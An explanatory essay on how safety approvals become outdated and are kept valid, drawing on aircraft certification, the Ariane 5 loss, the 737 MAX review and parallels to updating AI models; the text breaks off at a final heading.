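# Keeping Safety Requirements Valid After Approval, from Aircraft Upgrades to AI Updates

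## What a safety approval rests on and how it becomes outdated

A safety approval is a decision that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator usually makes this decision. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the developer often makes the decision under its own policy. An approval covers the system as it was on the approval date and applies the requirements of that time. But aircraft fly for decades, during which their owners replace equipment, load new software and take on new missions, and engineers learn of dangers that nobody had listed. AI developers face the same problem on a shorter timescale, since they may update a model, connect it to new tools or sell it for new purposes within months of release. Both fields need a way to tell whether an old approval still holds.

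### The parts of an approval

Aviation's central approval is the type certificate, which an authority issues for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Under the US rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations for which the FAA records compliance, and any other conditions. The type design consists mainly of drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes. It must also include enough data to judge later products of the same type by comparison.

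The regulations in that package are normally those in effect on the day of application. An application for a transport aircraft lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. If the applicant misses the deadline, it must meet the rules in effect on a later date, which can be no more than five years before the certificate is issued. The requirements baseline, the dated set of requirements behind the approval, is therefore fairly recent when the FAA issues the certificate, but it can later become as old as the design.

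The applicant then submits test reports and computations as evidence. The FAA must find that the design meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Reliability flight tests last at least 300 hours for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine and 150 hours for others. These hours are a small sample of the flying that will follow, so the finding also relies on assumptions about how crews will operate the aircraft and in what conditions.

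The hazards are harder to see in a type certificate because they are implicit in its rules, which were written after someone judged particular failures dangerous. A safety case makes this reasoning explicit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The method developed in industries such as petrochemicals and transport. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in those industries to doubt that design rules alone made companies examine their systems' safety thoroughly. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and its author has to persuade the reader otherwise. Critics object that an adequate case is so hard to write and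 review that the document can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, beyond most practitioners' good opinion of the method.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid sketch a safety case for a computer-based control system. An analysis of the system's functions yields three hazards. The engineers claim that one hazard cannot occur and support this with a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. They claim only that the other two are rare enough, and support this with fault trees, diagrams that combine component failure rates into a rate for the whole system. In a separate branch of the safety case, they argue that the software's developers worked with a rigour that matched the hazards.

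A safety case depends on conditions outside its argument. The hazard list must be complete, the component failure rates must be right, and operators must stay within the limits the engineers assumed. Much of the case is also prediction, because developers usually write it before the system first runs.

### Four ways an approval stops being valid

A safety approval most obviously becomes outdated when the system changes. Owners correct faults, add functions and replace parts that nobody makes any more. Kelly and McDermid describe the "ripple effect" that follows. If a new component has a different failure rate, the fault tree that uses that rate changes too, which can undercut a claim about a hazard several steps away. They divide the work into a damage phase, in which engineers trace which claims the change has undercut, and a recovery phase, in which they repair them. A repair can undercut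 other claims, so the two phases may repeat several times. Engineers can also misjudge a change as too minor to trace, as happened with flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

An approval can also fail when the system stays the same but its use or surroundings change. Operators may want to run a plant beyond its planned life, as they did with Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors. People's habits may also drift. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in British train cabs that warns of a signal passed at danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that the driver will hear the buzzer and act. If it sounds more often than it needs to, the driver may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on, and the argument then no longer holds even though the buzzer works perfectly. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After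 A System Change*, make the same point about moving a system, since an assumption that is valid in one context may be invalid in another.

Knowledge of the hazards changes too, often because operating data contradict an estimate. Most estimates in a safety argument are not checked every month, but US aviation law requires manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft to report the engine shutdown rate of the world fleet, normally monthly. These aircraft may fly routes far from any airport only because their engines so rarely stop. The required rate is at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000 hours, for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, and half that for longer routes.

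Finally, the accepted standards change. Kelly and McDermid cite the Lauda Air accident, in which a thrust reverser deployed in flight. This device directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. After the accident, regulators added a requirement on inadvertent deployment. Engineers often know of a danger for some time before a standard covers it.

These changes raise two questions: whether the system still meets its requirements, and whether those requirements are still the right ones. An aircraft that met all the older rules before the Lauda Air accident still met them afterward, and its owner could have repeated and passed every original test without learning anything about thrust reversers. Modifying a system mainly casts doubt on its compliance, while new knowledge and new standards cast doubt on the requirements, even if nobody has changed the system. A change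 of use can cast doubt on either, and it is most dangerous when the requirements never mentioned the old use because everyone took it for granted.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European launcher, took off from Kourou on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a unit that the programme had carried over from the earlier Ariane 4 with practically the same design and software.

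The unit was the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The main computer uses these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 had two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Before launch, part of the software aligns the unit by finding the direction of gravity and of north. This calculation assumes the rocket is standing still, so it is meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart quickly without a normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it for commonality, so the alignment software ran for about 40 seconds of flight.

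One of its results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

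This was true on Ariane 4, because the rocket's path in the first 40 seconds could not push the value past the limit. The assumption held flight after flight, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer. The computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it was at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

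The unit had done what its specification required. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that document, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously, including under some conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never on the trajectory it would fly. The shutdown also followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any software exception. That rule was meant for random hardware faults, where a healthy standby takes over, but a design error affects both units at once. The baseline therefore kept a requirement that had lost its purpose and lacked one that the new rocket made essential.

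The Board acknowledged that the programme's reviews had caught thousands of other problems, but the supplier could also have exposed this one by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals on a turntable. The programme had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the complete flight. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. The Board accepted the arguments for that decision as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in treating earlier qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, as proof for a new application.

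The Board's recommendations included identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, putting trajectory data into specifications, and giving the documents that justify the code the same attention as the code. ESA's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), accepted all the recommendations. Its corrective measures included switching off the alignment function after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the inertial unit's electronics. The Board also argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. If the inertial unit had come with one, an engineer could have compared it with the Ariane 5 flight plan and seen the conflict on paper.

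### Certifying products and qualifying pilots

Aviation law rarely sets expiry dates for product approvals. A US type certificate stays in effect until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. The British rule, the CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*, provides for an unlimited duration. Each aircraft also has its own airworthiness certificate. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, a standard certificate remains effective as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

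A pilot's certificate normally has no expiry date either, according to the rule quoted in Angle of Attack's *Duration of Pilot and Instructor Certificates and Privileges*, but the right to use it lapses without regular checks. The eCFR's *§ 61.56 Flight review* bars most pilots from acting as pilot in command unless they have completed a review, with at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground, within roughly the past two years. Airline captains face a stricter rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, which requires a proficiency check every 12 months and, within every six months, either another check or an approved simulator course. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes the examiner's job as making sure that crew members reach the standard before release from training and maintain it in service.

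*To Certify or Qualify AI*, by Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, compares the two systems and explains why they differ. An inspector can compare an aircraft with its approved design, but there is no objective way to know whether a pilot has "changed", so the authorities retest pilots at set intervals. Examiners cannot test every situation a pilot might face and must judge from a sample. The flight review also has an advantage over the product certificate because it must cover the *current* operating rules. A pilot's requirements are therefore updated with each review, while an aircraft's can stay as they were on the date of application.

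There is disagreement about which of these models suits AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says aviation should treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human, because calling AI a copilot blurs the designer's responsibility. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance. For learning systems, the FAA raises the possibility of recurrent certification, which is close to the arrangement for pilots. Aviation Week's opinion piece *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* goes further, arguing that regulators should judge neural networks by their performance, just as check rides test pilots without examining their brains.

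The two positions are closer than they look. The FAA's objection concerns who is responsible for the system, and a designer can be responsible for a network that examiners test by sampling. The FAA also grants that designers cannot trace a network's internal numbers back to the requirements it should meet, although they can trace conventional software this way. A fixed AI model therefore resembles an aircraft because anyone with the file can verify that it has not changed, but it also resembles a pilot because reading the file does not show how the model will perform.

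Better prompting or new tools can also make a released model more capable, even if its file is unchanged. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in an illustrative safety case, which argues that an AI system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from prompting and surrounding software, with a further allowance for additional training. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

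## Writing requirements for technology the rules did not foresee

The rules in force on the date of application protect people only from dangers that the rule-writers had thought of. Aircraft designers regularly introduce technology that the rules don't cover. In the 1980s they put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces of an airliner, and two decades later they connected such computers to passenger networks. A general rule for a new technology can take more than ten years to write, so the FAA has a quicker method, the special condition, a requirement for one particular design.

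### How a special condition works

Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA writes a new requirement when it finds that the existing rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for a design because of a novel or unusual feature. The requirement is whatever the FAA considers necessary to reach the level of safety that the existing rules establish. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the final requirement joins the certification basis, the exact list of rules that the design must meet. If the manufacturer later puts the same feature into another model on the same type certificate, the requirement applies to that model too. The FAA (2026) used this procedure for ZeroAvia's ZA601, an aircraft engine whose unusual feature is an electric motor as the main source of propulsion.

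Because the FAA needs both findings, it cannot use special conditions to modernise old rules. When it drafted the conditions for the Airbus A320, a commenter asked it to lower the limit on rudder pedal force in a sideslip from 180 pounds to 150, as it had done for a related rule in 1978. The FAA refused because the A320's rudder was conventional. If the limit was too high, it was too high for every airliner and should be changed through general rulemaking.

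For modifications to approved aircraft, paragraph (d) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, section 21.101, sets almost the same test. The FAA applies it to the rules in effect on the date of application for the change, and the special condition must provide the same level of safety as those rules. This requirement holds for a novel feature even when the FAA judges the change not significant, although the applicant can then often meet older versions of the ordinary rules.

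An equivalent-safety finding applies when a suitable rule exists and the design does not literally meet it, but the applicant argues that other factors compensate. For example, a fuel-tank rule in the eCFR required manufacturers to show that their tank systems met the current requirements and to supply the maintenance instructions that would keep ignition sources from developing. The FAA could still approve a report with unmet provisions if those provisions were "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". An applicant without such factors has to ask for an exemption.

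Both tools depend on the word "equivalent", and it is not obvious how to compare the safety of a steel cable with that of a computer program.

### Fly-by-wire on the Airbus A320

Airbus applied for approval of the A320 in February 1984. Its pilots steer with a small stick beside the seat. Computers read the stick and send electrical signals to the hydraulic actuators that move most of the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's* (1987) reported that the FAA had developed about 25 special conditions for the aircraft. The final versions, in the FAA's *Special Conditions* of December 1988, cover subjects from lightning to the flight data recorder.

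An aircraft with electrical flight controls needs electricity throughout the flight. The existing rule on losing normal electrical power referred to at least five minutes, which the FAA judged no longer relevant to modern designs. The FAA required Airbus to show that the A320 could continue and land safely without its engine-driven generators. The test case was a failure at night, in cloud, at the worst phase of flight. The aircraft had to keep flying for 30 minutes in those conditions and then, in clear weather, for a time based on the longest flight for which Airbus sought approval. Airbus's design uses a small turbine that drops into the airstream, and batteries supply power for the roughly seven seconds before the turbine's generator starts.

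The FAA could use a number to define equivalence for the computers that control the engines. Airliners with older hydromechanical controls lost control of an engine's thrust about once in 100,000 hours, so the new system had to do at least as well. One commenter thought this unnecessary because existing rules required engines to tolerate single failures and to be isolated from each other. The FAA replied that the good safety record under those rules came almost entirely from hydromechanical engines. Since the record reflected both the rules and the old technology, nobody could assume that it would carry over to computer-controlled engines.

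No such number existed for the side sticks. In an ordinary cockpit the two control columns move together, so each pilot feels what the other is doing. The A320's sticks are not connected, and three commenters worried about confusion during landing or an evasive manoeuvre. The FAA acknowledged research showing that some form of coupling was "highly desirable", but it did not consider the lack of coupling unsafe in itself and required only an adequate evaluation of the design. That requirement is much weaker than the one for the engine computers, and it leaves the evaluators to judge what "equivalent" means.

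One of the conditions required continued checks on an assumption behind the approval. The A320 uses its control surfaces to reduce the loads on its structure in turbulence, so when engineers calculate how strong the structure must be, they have to assume that the computers will work. The condition therefore required monitoring of the system's reliability in service. Two commenters objected that this was either out of place in an approval or already standard practice. The FAA kept the requirement because no existing rule made anyone report component failures in such a system. If the system proved less reliable than Airbus had estimated, the maintenance schedule, design loads or operating limits might have to change.

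A fatal A320 accident in France, while US approval was still pending, also led the FAA to change the conditions before it had finished them. An organisation that observed the investigation asked for the flight recorder to capture more data. On a conventional aircraft, an investigator can work out what the pilot did from the position of a control surface. On the A320, computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces, so the recorder has to capture both the pilot's inputs and the surface positions. The FAA normally resists late requests because they cause manufacturers hardship, but it accepted nearly all of these with Airbus's agreement.

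The FAA (2012) later applied the conditions to the A318, A319 and A321. In 2006 it again wrote special conditions on side sticks and loss of electrical power, this time for the much larger A380.

### Network security on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 has three groups of networks, or domains. One controls the aircraft, another handles the airline's business, and the third gives passengers entertainment and internet access. Earlier aircraft isolated their safety-related networks, but Boeing's design let passengers connect to a domain linked to the other two. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008), neither the rules nor the accepted methods of safety assessment dealt with unauthorised access to aircraft systems. Those methods work well for parts that fail at random, but an attacker chooses the moment and the target, so a failure rate collected in service is of little use for estimating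 the risk.

The FAA then required, in a single sentence, that the design prevent all accidental or malicious changes to the first two domains, and all adverse impacts on them, from anywhere in the passenger domain. It wrote a separate condition for access from outside the aircraft, such as through wireless airline systems and satellite links.

Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, thought the requirement was both too absolute and too vague. It argued that a duty to prevent *all* adverse impacts allows no residual risk, and that nobody could demonstrate compliance for an aircraft's whole life because attackers' methods change quickly. The only sure way to comply would be to cut the passengers' network off completely, without even a shared satellite link. Airbus proposed that manufacturers should identify the threats and mitigate any that reduced safety. The FAA said Airbus had understood "all"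 correctly but kept the word, answering that designers could share equipment between domains without letting unauthorised users through.

Airbus complained that the sentence was vague and that applicants could interpret it in too many ways. The FAA agreed that applicants needed guidance. It had already developed detailed compliance criteria for the 787 and hoped that industry committees would produce general ones. But it had deliberately left the method open. When the Air Line Pilots Association asked for a backup way for the crew to disconnect passengers, the FAA declined to prescribe one because a system that disconnected them automatically might work just as well.

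Later requirements have moved partway towards Airbus's position. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for a modified Boeing 757 require the applicant, Honeywell, to identify and assess threats and to implement effective protection. That protection must still cover all adverse impacts. Honeywell must also give operators procedures for keeping the aircraft airworthy, including for later modifications that could weaken the safeguards. A requirement to assess threats suits a long-lived aircraft better than a flat prohibition, because engineers can repeat the assessment when attackers learn something new.

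### Turning special conditions into general rules

After the 787, the FAA wrote cybersecurity conditions for every new transport aircraft and every relevant design change. It wrote 68 of these from 2013 to 2022. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed to replace them with a general rule. Applicants would have to identify and assess the security risks from deliberate unauthorised electronic access, mitigate them as necessary for safety, and write the maintenance instructions that keep the protection working. They would have to assess systems both separately and in relation to each other, because an attack can spread from one to the next.

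The FAA's strongest argument for the change was consistency. Requirements written project by project can become inconsistent with each other. They can also differ from those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so a manufacturer has to satisfy both. The government's costs matter little to the case. The FAA estimated that an average special condition takes 170 hours of its time and costs $13,498, or about $918,000 for all 68. It had no figure for what manufacturers spend.

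Industry and government experts agreed early on the substance of the rules. An advisory committee took on the task in December 2014, and its working group of these experts made unanimous recommendations in 2016. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to consider them. EASA, whose staff had taken part in the group, finished its own rules in July 2020. The FAA published its proposal four years later. As of 1 June 2026, it had still not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

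The conditions for Honeywell's 757 took effect the same day. In them, 18 years after the 787 conditions, the FAA again described network connections as novel or unusual and wrote that its regulations were not written with them in mind. This is legally correct because the FAA compares a feature with the technology the rule-writers had in mind, however common the feature has since become. The FAA skipped the usual round of comments before issuing the conditions because earlier rounds on the same text had drawn no substantive comments.

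Updating the rules on electrical power has taken even longer. The FAA dropped the five-minute figure for the A320 in 1988, and it was still amending special conditions on electrical power for Boeing's 777-9 in 2025. In June 2026 it proposed a broad update of the airliner rules that would add frequently used special conditions and exemptions to the general text and reduce the need for equivalent-safety findings. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists flight without normal electrical power among the subjects covered. The FAA has since extended the comment period.

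The special conditions protected new aircraft throughout these delays, but the delays show that the temporary method can become the normal one. A manufacturer planning a new design then has to guess from past decisions what the FAA will require.

A general rule can also leave some risks uncovered. The FAA's cybersecurity proposal does not cover physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming, or threats that cannot affect safety, such as the theft of passengers' credit card details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from jamming and from spoofing, the sending of false signals. It also found that text messages between pilots and the ground could be intercepted and forged. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a clearance. The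 weakness lies partly in the design of the communication protocols, which an aircraft manufacturer cannot fix alone.

### Rules that state only the objective

Even after regulators codify a special condition, a new invention may expose another gap in the rules. The FAA had this problem with small aircraft. In 2009, its *Certification of Turbojets* proposed new rules for light jets because FAA staff were processing so many special conditions, exemptions and equivalent-safety findings for them. In December 2016, the FAA went much further and rewrote Part 23, its standards for small aeroplanes, as performance-based rules. These rules state the safety objective and let the applicant choose the method, subject to the FAA's acceptance.

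The rule on stall warnings shows the difference. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The old Part 23 required the warning to begin at least five knots above the stalling speed. The new version requires a clear and distinctive warning with enough margin to prevent an inadvertent stall. Most of the detailed numbers are now in technical standards that industry committees write and the FAA accepts as one way to comply. A committee can revise such a standard without federal rulemaking, and an applicant with an unusual aircraft can propose another method.

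The FAA's 2024 cybersecurity proposal offers weak evidence that broad rules last longer. It left out small aeroplanes because the FAA considered three general provisions of the rewritten Part 23 sufficient. But the FAA also considered its helicopter rules sufficient, though it had not rewritten them in this way, and it found the airliner rules' broad provision on system safety inadequate for network attacks. A broad objective helps only if the methods people use to assess it can detect the new danger.

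Flexible requirements make approval less predictable. An applicant can measure five knots, but "enough margin" means whatever the FAA will accept, and the applicant may not find out what that is until it has spent heavily on the design. Airbus had made the same complaint about the 787's one-sentence condition. Published standards restore much of the certainty for conventional designs. They help least with the unusual designs for which the FAA wanted flexibility, because nobody has yet written standards for them.

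### Cyber requirements for older weapons

Another limit of special conditions, which different wording cannot fix, is that they apply only when someone seeks approval for a new design or a change. A 757 without Honeywell's modification receives no cybersecurity condition, which is reasonable if its networks are still isolated. Military equipment shows what can happen when systems are connected without new requirements being added.

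GAO reported in October 2018 that the US Defense Department's own testers had found serious cybersecurity vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. The testers often used simple tools. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day, and another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic.

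The most important cause here is when the requirements were written. The department had spent decades adding software and network connections to its weapons, but it gave their cybersecurity little priority until a few years before the review. Many programmes had therefore fixed their requirements and designs before anyone asked for protection against cyberattack. A weapon could pass every test in its baseline and still be easy for an attacker to take over. GAO warned that adding security late in development, or after delivery, is harder and more expensive than designing it in. Known weaknesses were not always fixed either. In one programme, testers found that only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment had been corrected.

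When GAO returned to the subject in March 2021, the department had improved its access to experts and its testing, but some of the contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements, or gave no criteria for accepting the work or means of verifying it. The Air Force was the only military service that had issued service-wide guidance on putting such requirements into contracts. A contractor has to build only what the contract specifies, even if the government considers security essential, and changing the contract later costs money. Civil aviation avoids part of this problem because a special condition binds the applicant before approval, whatever its customers have asked for.

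### Machine learning

Neural networks raise the same difficulty as fly-by-wire did, because the accepted methods were developed for another technology. Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers must trace code back to requirements and show that their tests have exercised it. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own.

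These criteria are useful when programmers write a system's behaviour as explicit decisions. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The code that runs the network may be little more than repeated multiplication and addition, and a single input can exercise almost all of it. A developer could report complete coverage after very few tests and still know almost nothing about how the network responds to fog or an unfamiliar runway. Traceability also fails, as the FAA concedes, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

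EASA addresses this with a set of methods it calls learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures how well the model performs on data not used in training. The developer must then verify the model again on the hardware that will run it, because converting it for an aircraft computer can change its outputs. EASA set out this approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI for comment in November 2025. A joint group from SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked on a process standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

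All these efforts, like the FAA's AI roadmap, start with models that developers train and freeze before use. If a model kept learning in service, each aircraft in a fleet could end up with a different version, and the test results would not apply to any of them.

A frozen model still becomes outdated. After retraining it, the developer has to check any new data, repeat the performance tests and verify the converted model again, but may be able to reuse the requirements, the definition of operating conditions and some of the test data. With conventional software, engineers can often limit the work by tracing which functions a modification affects, but retraining may change every weight at once. A model that improves in fog can become less accurate in bright sunlight, so the developer has to test it across the whole range of conditions.

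## Deciding which aircraft changes reopen an approval

Existing requirements cover most aircraft modifications, such as a heavier engine or a longer fuselage. But the FAA keeps amending those requirements, so there are several versions of them. The manufacturer usually prefers to meet the version it met the first time, because it has already designed and tested for that one. Two sections of the US regulations, 21.19 and 21.101, together known as the changed product rule, determine which version applies.

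### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer an aircraft with a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. The FAA wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that this was not a great burden at the time because standards changed little over short periods. When technology and the standards began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor started requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive changes. For smaller changes, the applicant could normally choose between the original standards and the current ones. The FAA could not require the current standards solely to make the aircraft safer.

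By the 1990s, manufacturers were launching fewer completely new designs and keeping old ones in production for decades. Each model differed little from the one before it, but these changes could add up until the latest model differed greatly from the original, even though it was still approved under many of the same rules.

Suppose a manufacturer raises an airliner's maximum weight by 4 per cent five times. The fifth version's maximum weight is then about 22 per cent above the original's (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.217). The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an industry committee that advises the agency, gives 10 per cent as the historical dividing line between significant and lesser changes. Each increase is well below that threshold, but the total exceeds it after the third, when the maximum weight is 12.5 per cent above the original.

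The June 2000 rule reversed the default by requiring applicants to meet the latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, unless an exception applies. The FAA extended this requirement to supplemental type certificates, the approvals that companies other than the original manufacturer use for their modifications. Otherwise a manufacturer could have avoided the newer standards by applying for a supplemental certificate.

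### From a proposed change to a set of rules

The FAA first decides whether the change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a new type certificate. Section 21.19 requires one if a change in design, power, thrust or weight calls for a "substantially complete investigation of compliance", such as replacing four wing-mounted engines with two. The whole aircraft must then meet current standards. The FAA calls such a change "substantial", a much higher threshold than for a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act.

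If the change is smaller, the FAA decides whether it is significant. Under the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the applicant groups related modifications, classifies each group and proposes the rules that should apply. The FAA then accepts or rejects the proposal. Under section 21.101 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a change is automatically significant if "the general configuration or the principles of construction are not retained", as when a manufacturer replaces a metal fuselage with a composite one. A change is also automatically significant if the "assumptions used for certification" of the existing product "do not remain valid", as when a manufacturer pressurises an originally unpressurised cabin or adapts a land aircraft to operate from water.

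The FAA must also consider a change together with all previous relevant changes, which addresses cases like the five weight increases. In the committee's example, the FAA should judge a 9 per cent increase followed by another of 10 per cent as a 19 per cent increase. The count restarts if the manufacturer has brought the affected areas up to the latest standards in the meantime.

If a change is not significant, the applicant may generally use earlier versions of the rules, but none older than those already in the type certificate. A significant change must meet the latest versions, but only for the altered parts and the affected areas, which are unaltered parts or functions whose compliance may depend on the change. For example, a heavier engine with a larger fan puts different loads on the wing and changes how the aircraft handles, so the engineers must show compliance again for both. The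 passenger seats can normally keep their older standards.

Even within an affected area, the applicant can ask to keep an older rule. The FAA may agree if complying with the newest rule "would not contribute materially to the level of safety" or would be impractical. It sometimes attaches conditions that make the design safer than the old rule requires, though not as safe as the new rule requires.

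The committee's second report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), describes a hypothetical airliner with a heavier engine. The manufacturer applies in February 2023 and expects approval in December 2027. A two-year delay then takes the project past the application's five-year life, so the manufacturer has to move its application date to February 2025. By then the FAA has updated its general rule on system safety. The new engine controls must meet the updated version. Existing systems that need only small adaptations can still follow the older version, because the update would add little safety there. Neighbouring systems in the same aircraft can therefore correctly follow different versions of the rule.

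### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 for approval of the 737-8 MAX, the first model in the fourth generation of an aircraft that dates from 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017. After two fatal crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had certified the flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a certification basis that combined rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. Boeing had also chosen to meet a few rules that took effect after it applied. About 40 regulations carried exceptions.

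The FAA could apply only parts of a rule. For crew alerts, it applied some paragraphs of the latest version, including those on alert colours and on warnings that need an immediate response. For cautions, which a pilot must notice at once but can act on later, it used a substitute, similar to a special condition, that the reviewers considered technically equivalent to the older rule. Other paragraphs did not apply, including one that requires warnings and cautions to reach the pilots through at least two senses and one that requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts.

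The reviewers needed considerable background knowledge to work this out, because the aircraft's data sheet was unclear. The data sheet also implied that a related rule, on whether crews can use the cockpit equipment safely, covered the entire aircraft, when the FAA had applied it only in part. Anyone using the data sheet to plan the next modification would have started from the wrong set of requirements.

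In December 2020 Congress tried to end the exception by barring the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system, with a two-year grace period for pending applications. Two MAX versions were still awaiting certification when the period ended. In December 2022 Congress let them keep the older system if Boeing made specified safety improvements to the other MAX aircraft as well.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had never doubted that the MAX could remain on the existing type certificate. The review concluded that the process worked well enough for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. This is more troubling than a violation would have been, because better enforcement would not have helped.

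The reviewers traced the weakness to several causes. Boeing had presented each change and its affected areas separately, and engineers did several of the risk analyses on subsystems rather than on the whole aircraft. The FAA's guidance on substantial changes mainly covered large structural alterations and left out software and the crew's role. Key terms such as "affect" had no clear definition, and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety features. The 737 still had its original type of architecture, in which each digital flight-control function has its own computer, only loosely connected to the others.

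The rule also covered only the areas a change affected, not the areas the change depended on. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and the new design did not affect them, so they were not counted as an affected area. But new flight-control software, MCAS, depended on them. The panel recommended that the FAA examine areas *affecting* a change as well as areas affected by it. It also wanted the FAA to treat the whole aircraft as affected until the applicant shows otherwise. Overlooking an interaction would then give an applicant more work, rather than less as under the existing practice.

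### The case for keeping older rules

A part that has flown for decades has a service record that a newly designed part lacks. Under FAA guidance, relevant service experience is one way to show that a newer rule would add little safety. In 2000 the agency also acknowledged that older designs had, in practice, features that served the purpose of most of the standards then in force. Christopher Hart, who chaired the 737 MAX panel, cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That average combines old and new designs, so it can't be used to measure how much safety is lost by applying older rules. Service experience is also valid evidence only while conditions stay the same, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

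Manufacturers also object to the cost. If one improvement forces a large part of an old aircraft to meet the newest rules, the owner may leave the aircraft as it is. Companies sell engine conversions for small aeroplanes that raise power by 73 to 188 per cent over the original design, and the extra power sometimes improves safety by helping the aircraft climb over obstacles. When the committee proposed criteria for requiring a new certificate, Richard Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association questioned why installing an autopilot or automatic landing system should count towards requiring one. The risk of discouraging improvements is a good reason to exempt changes that improve safety, but a weaker reason to exempt a manufacturer that wants more seats or range.

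The committee also argued that no single percentage can define a substantial change. It pointed out that Airbus had increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle airliners by about 30 per cent, and Cessna had increased those of its 560XL business jet by up to 87 per cent, yet neither project required a substantially complete investigation of compliance. These cases support the committee's point that aircraft differ in how much growth they can absorb, and also show how far a design can grow under one certificate.

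### Proposals to revise the rule

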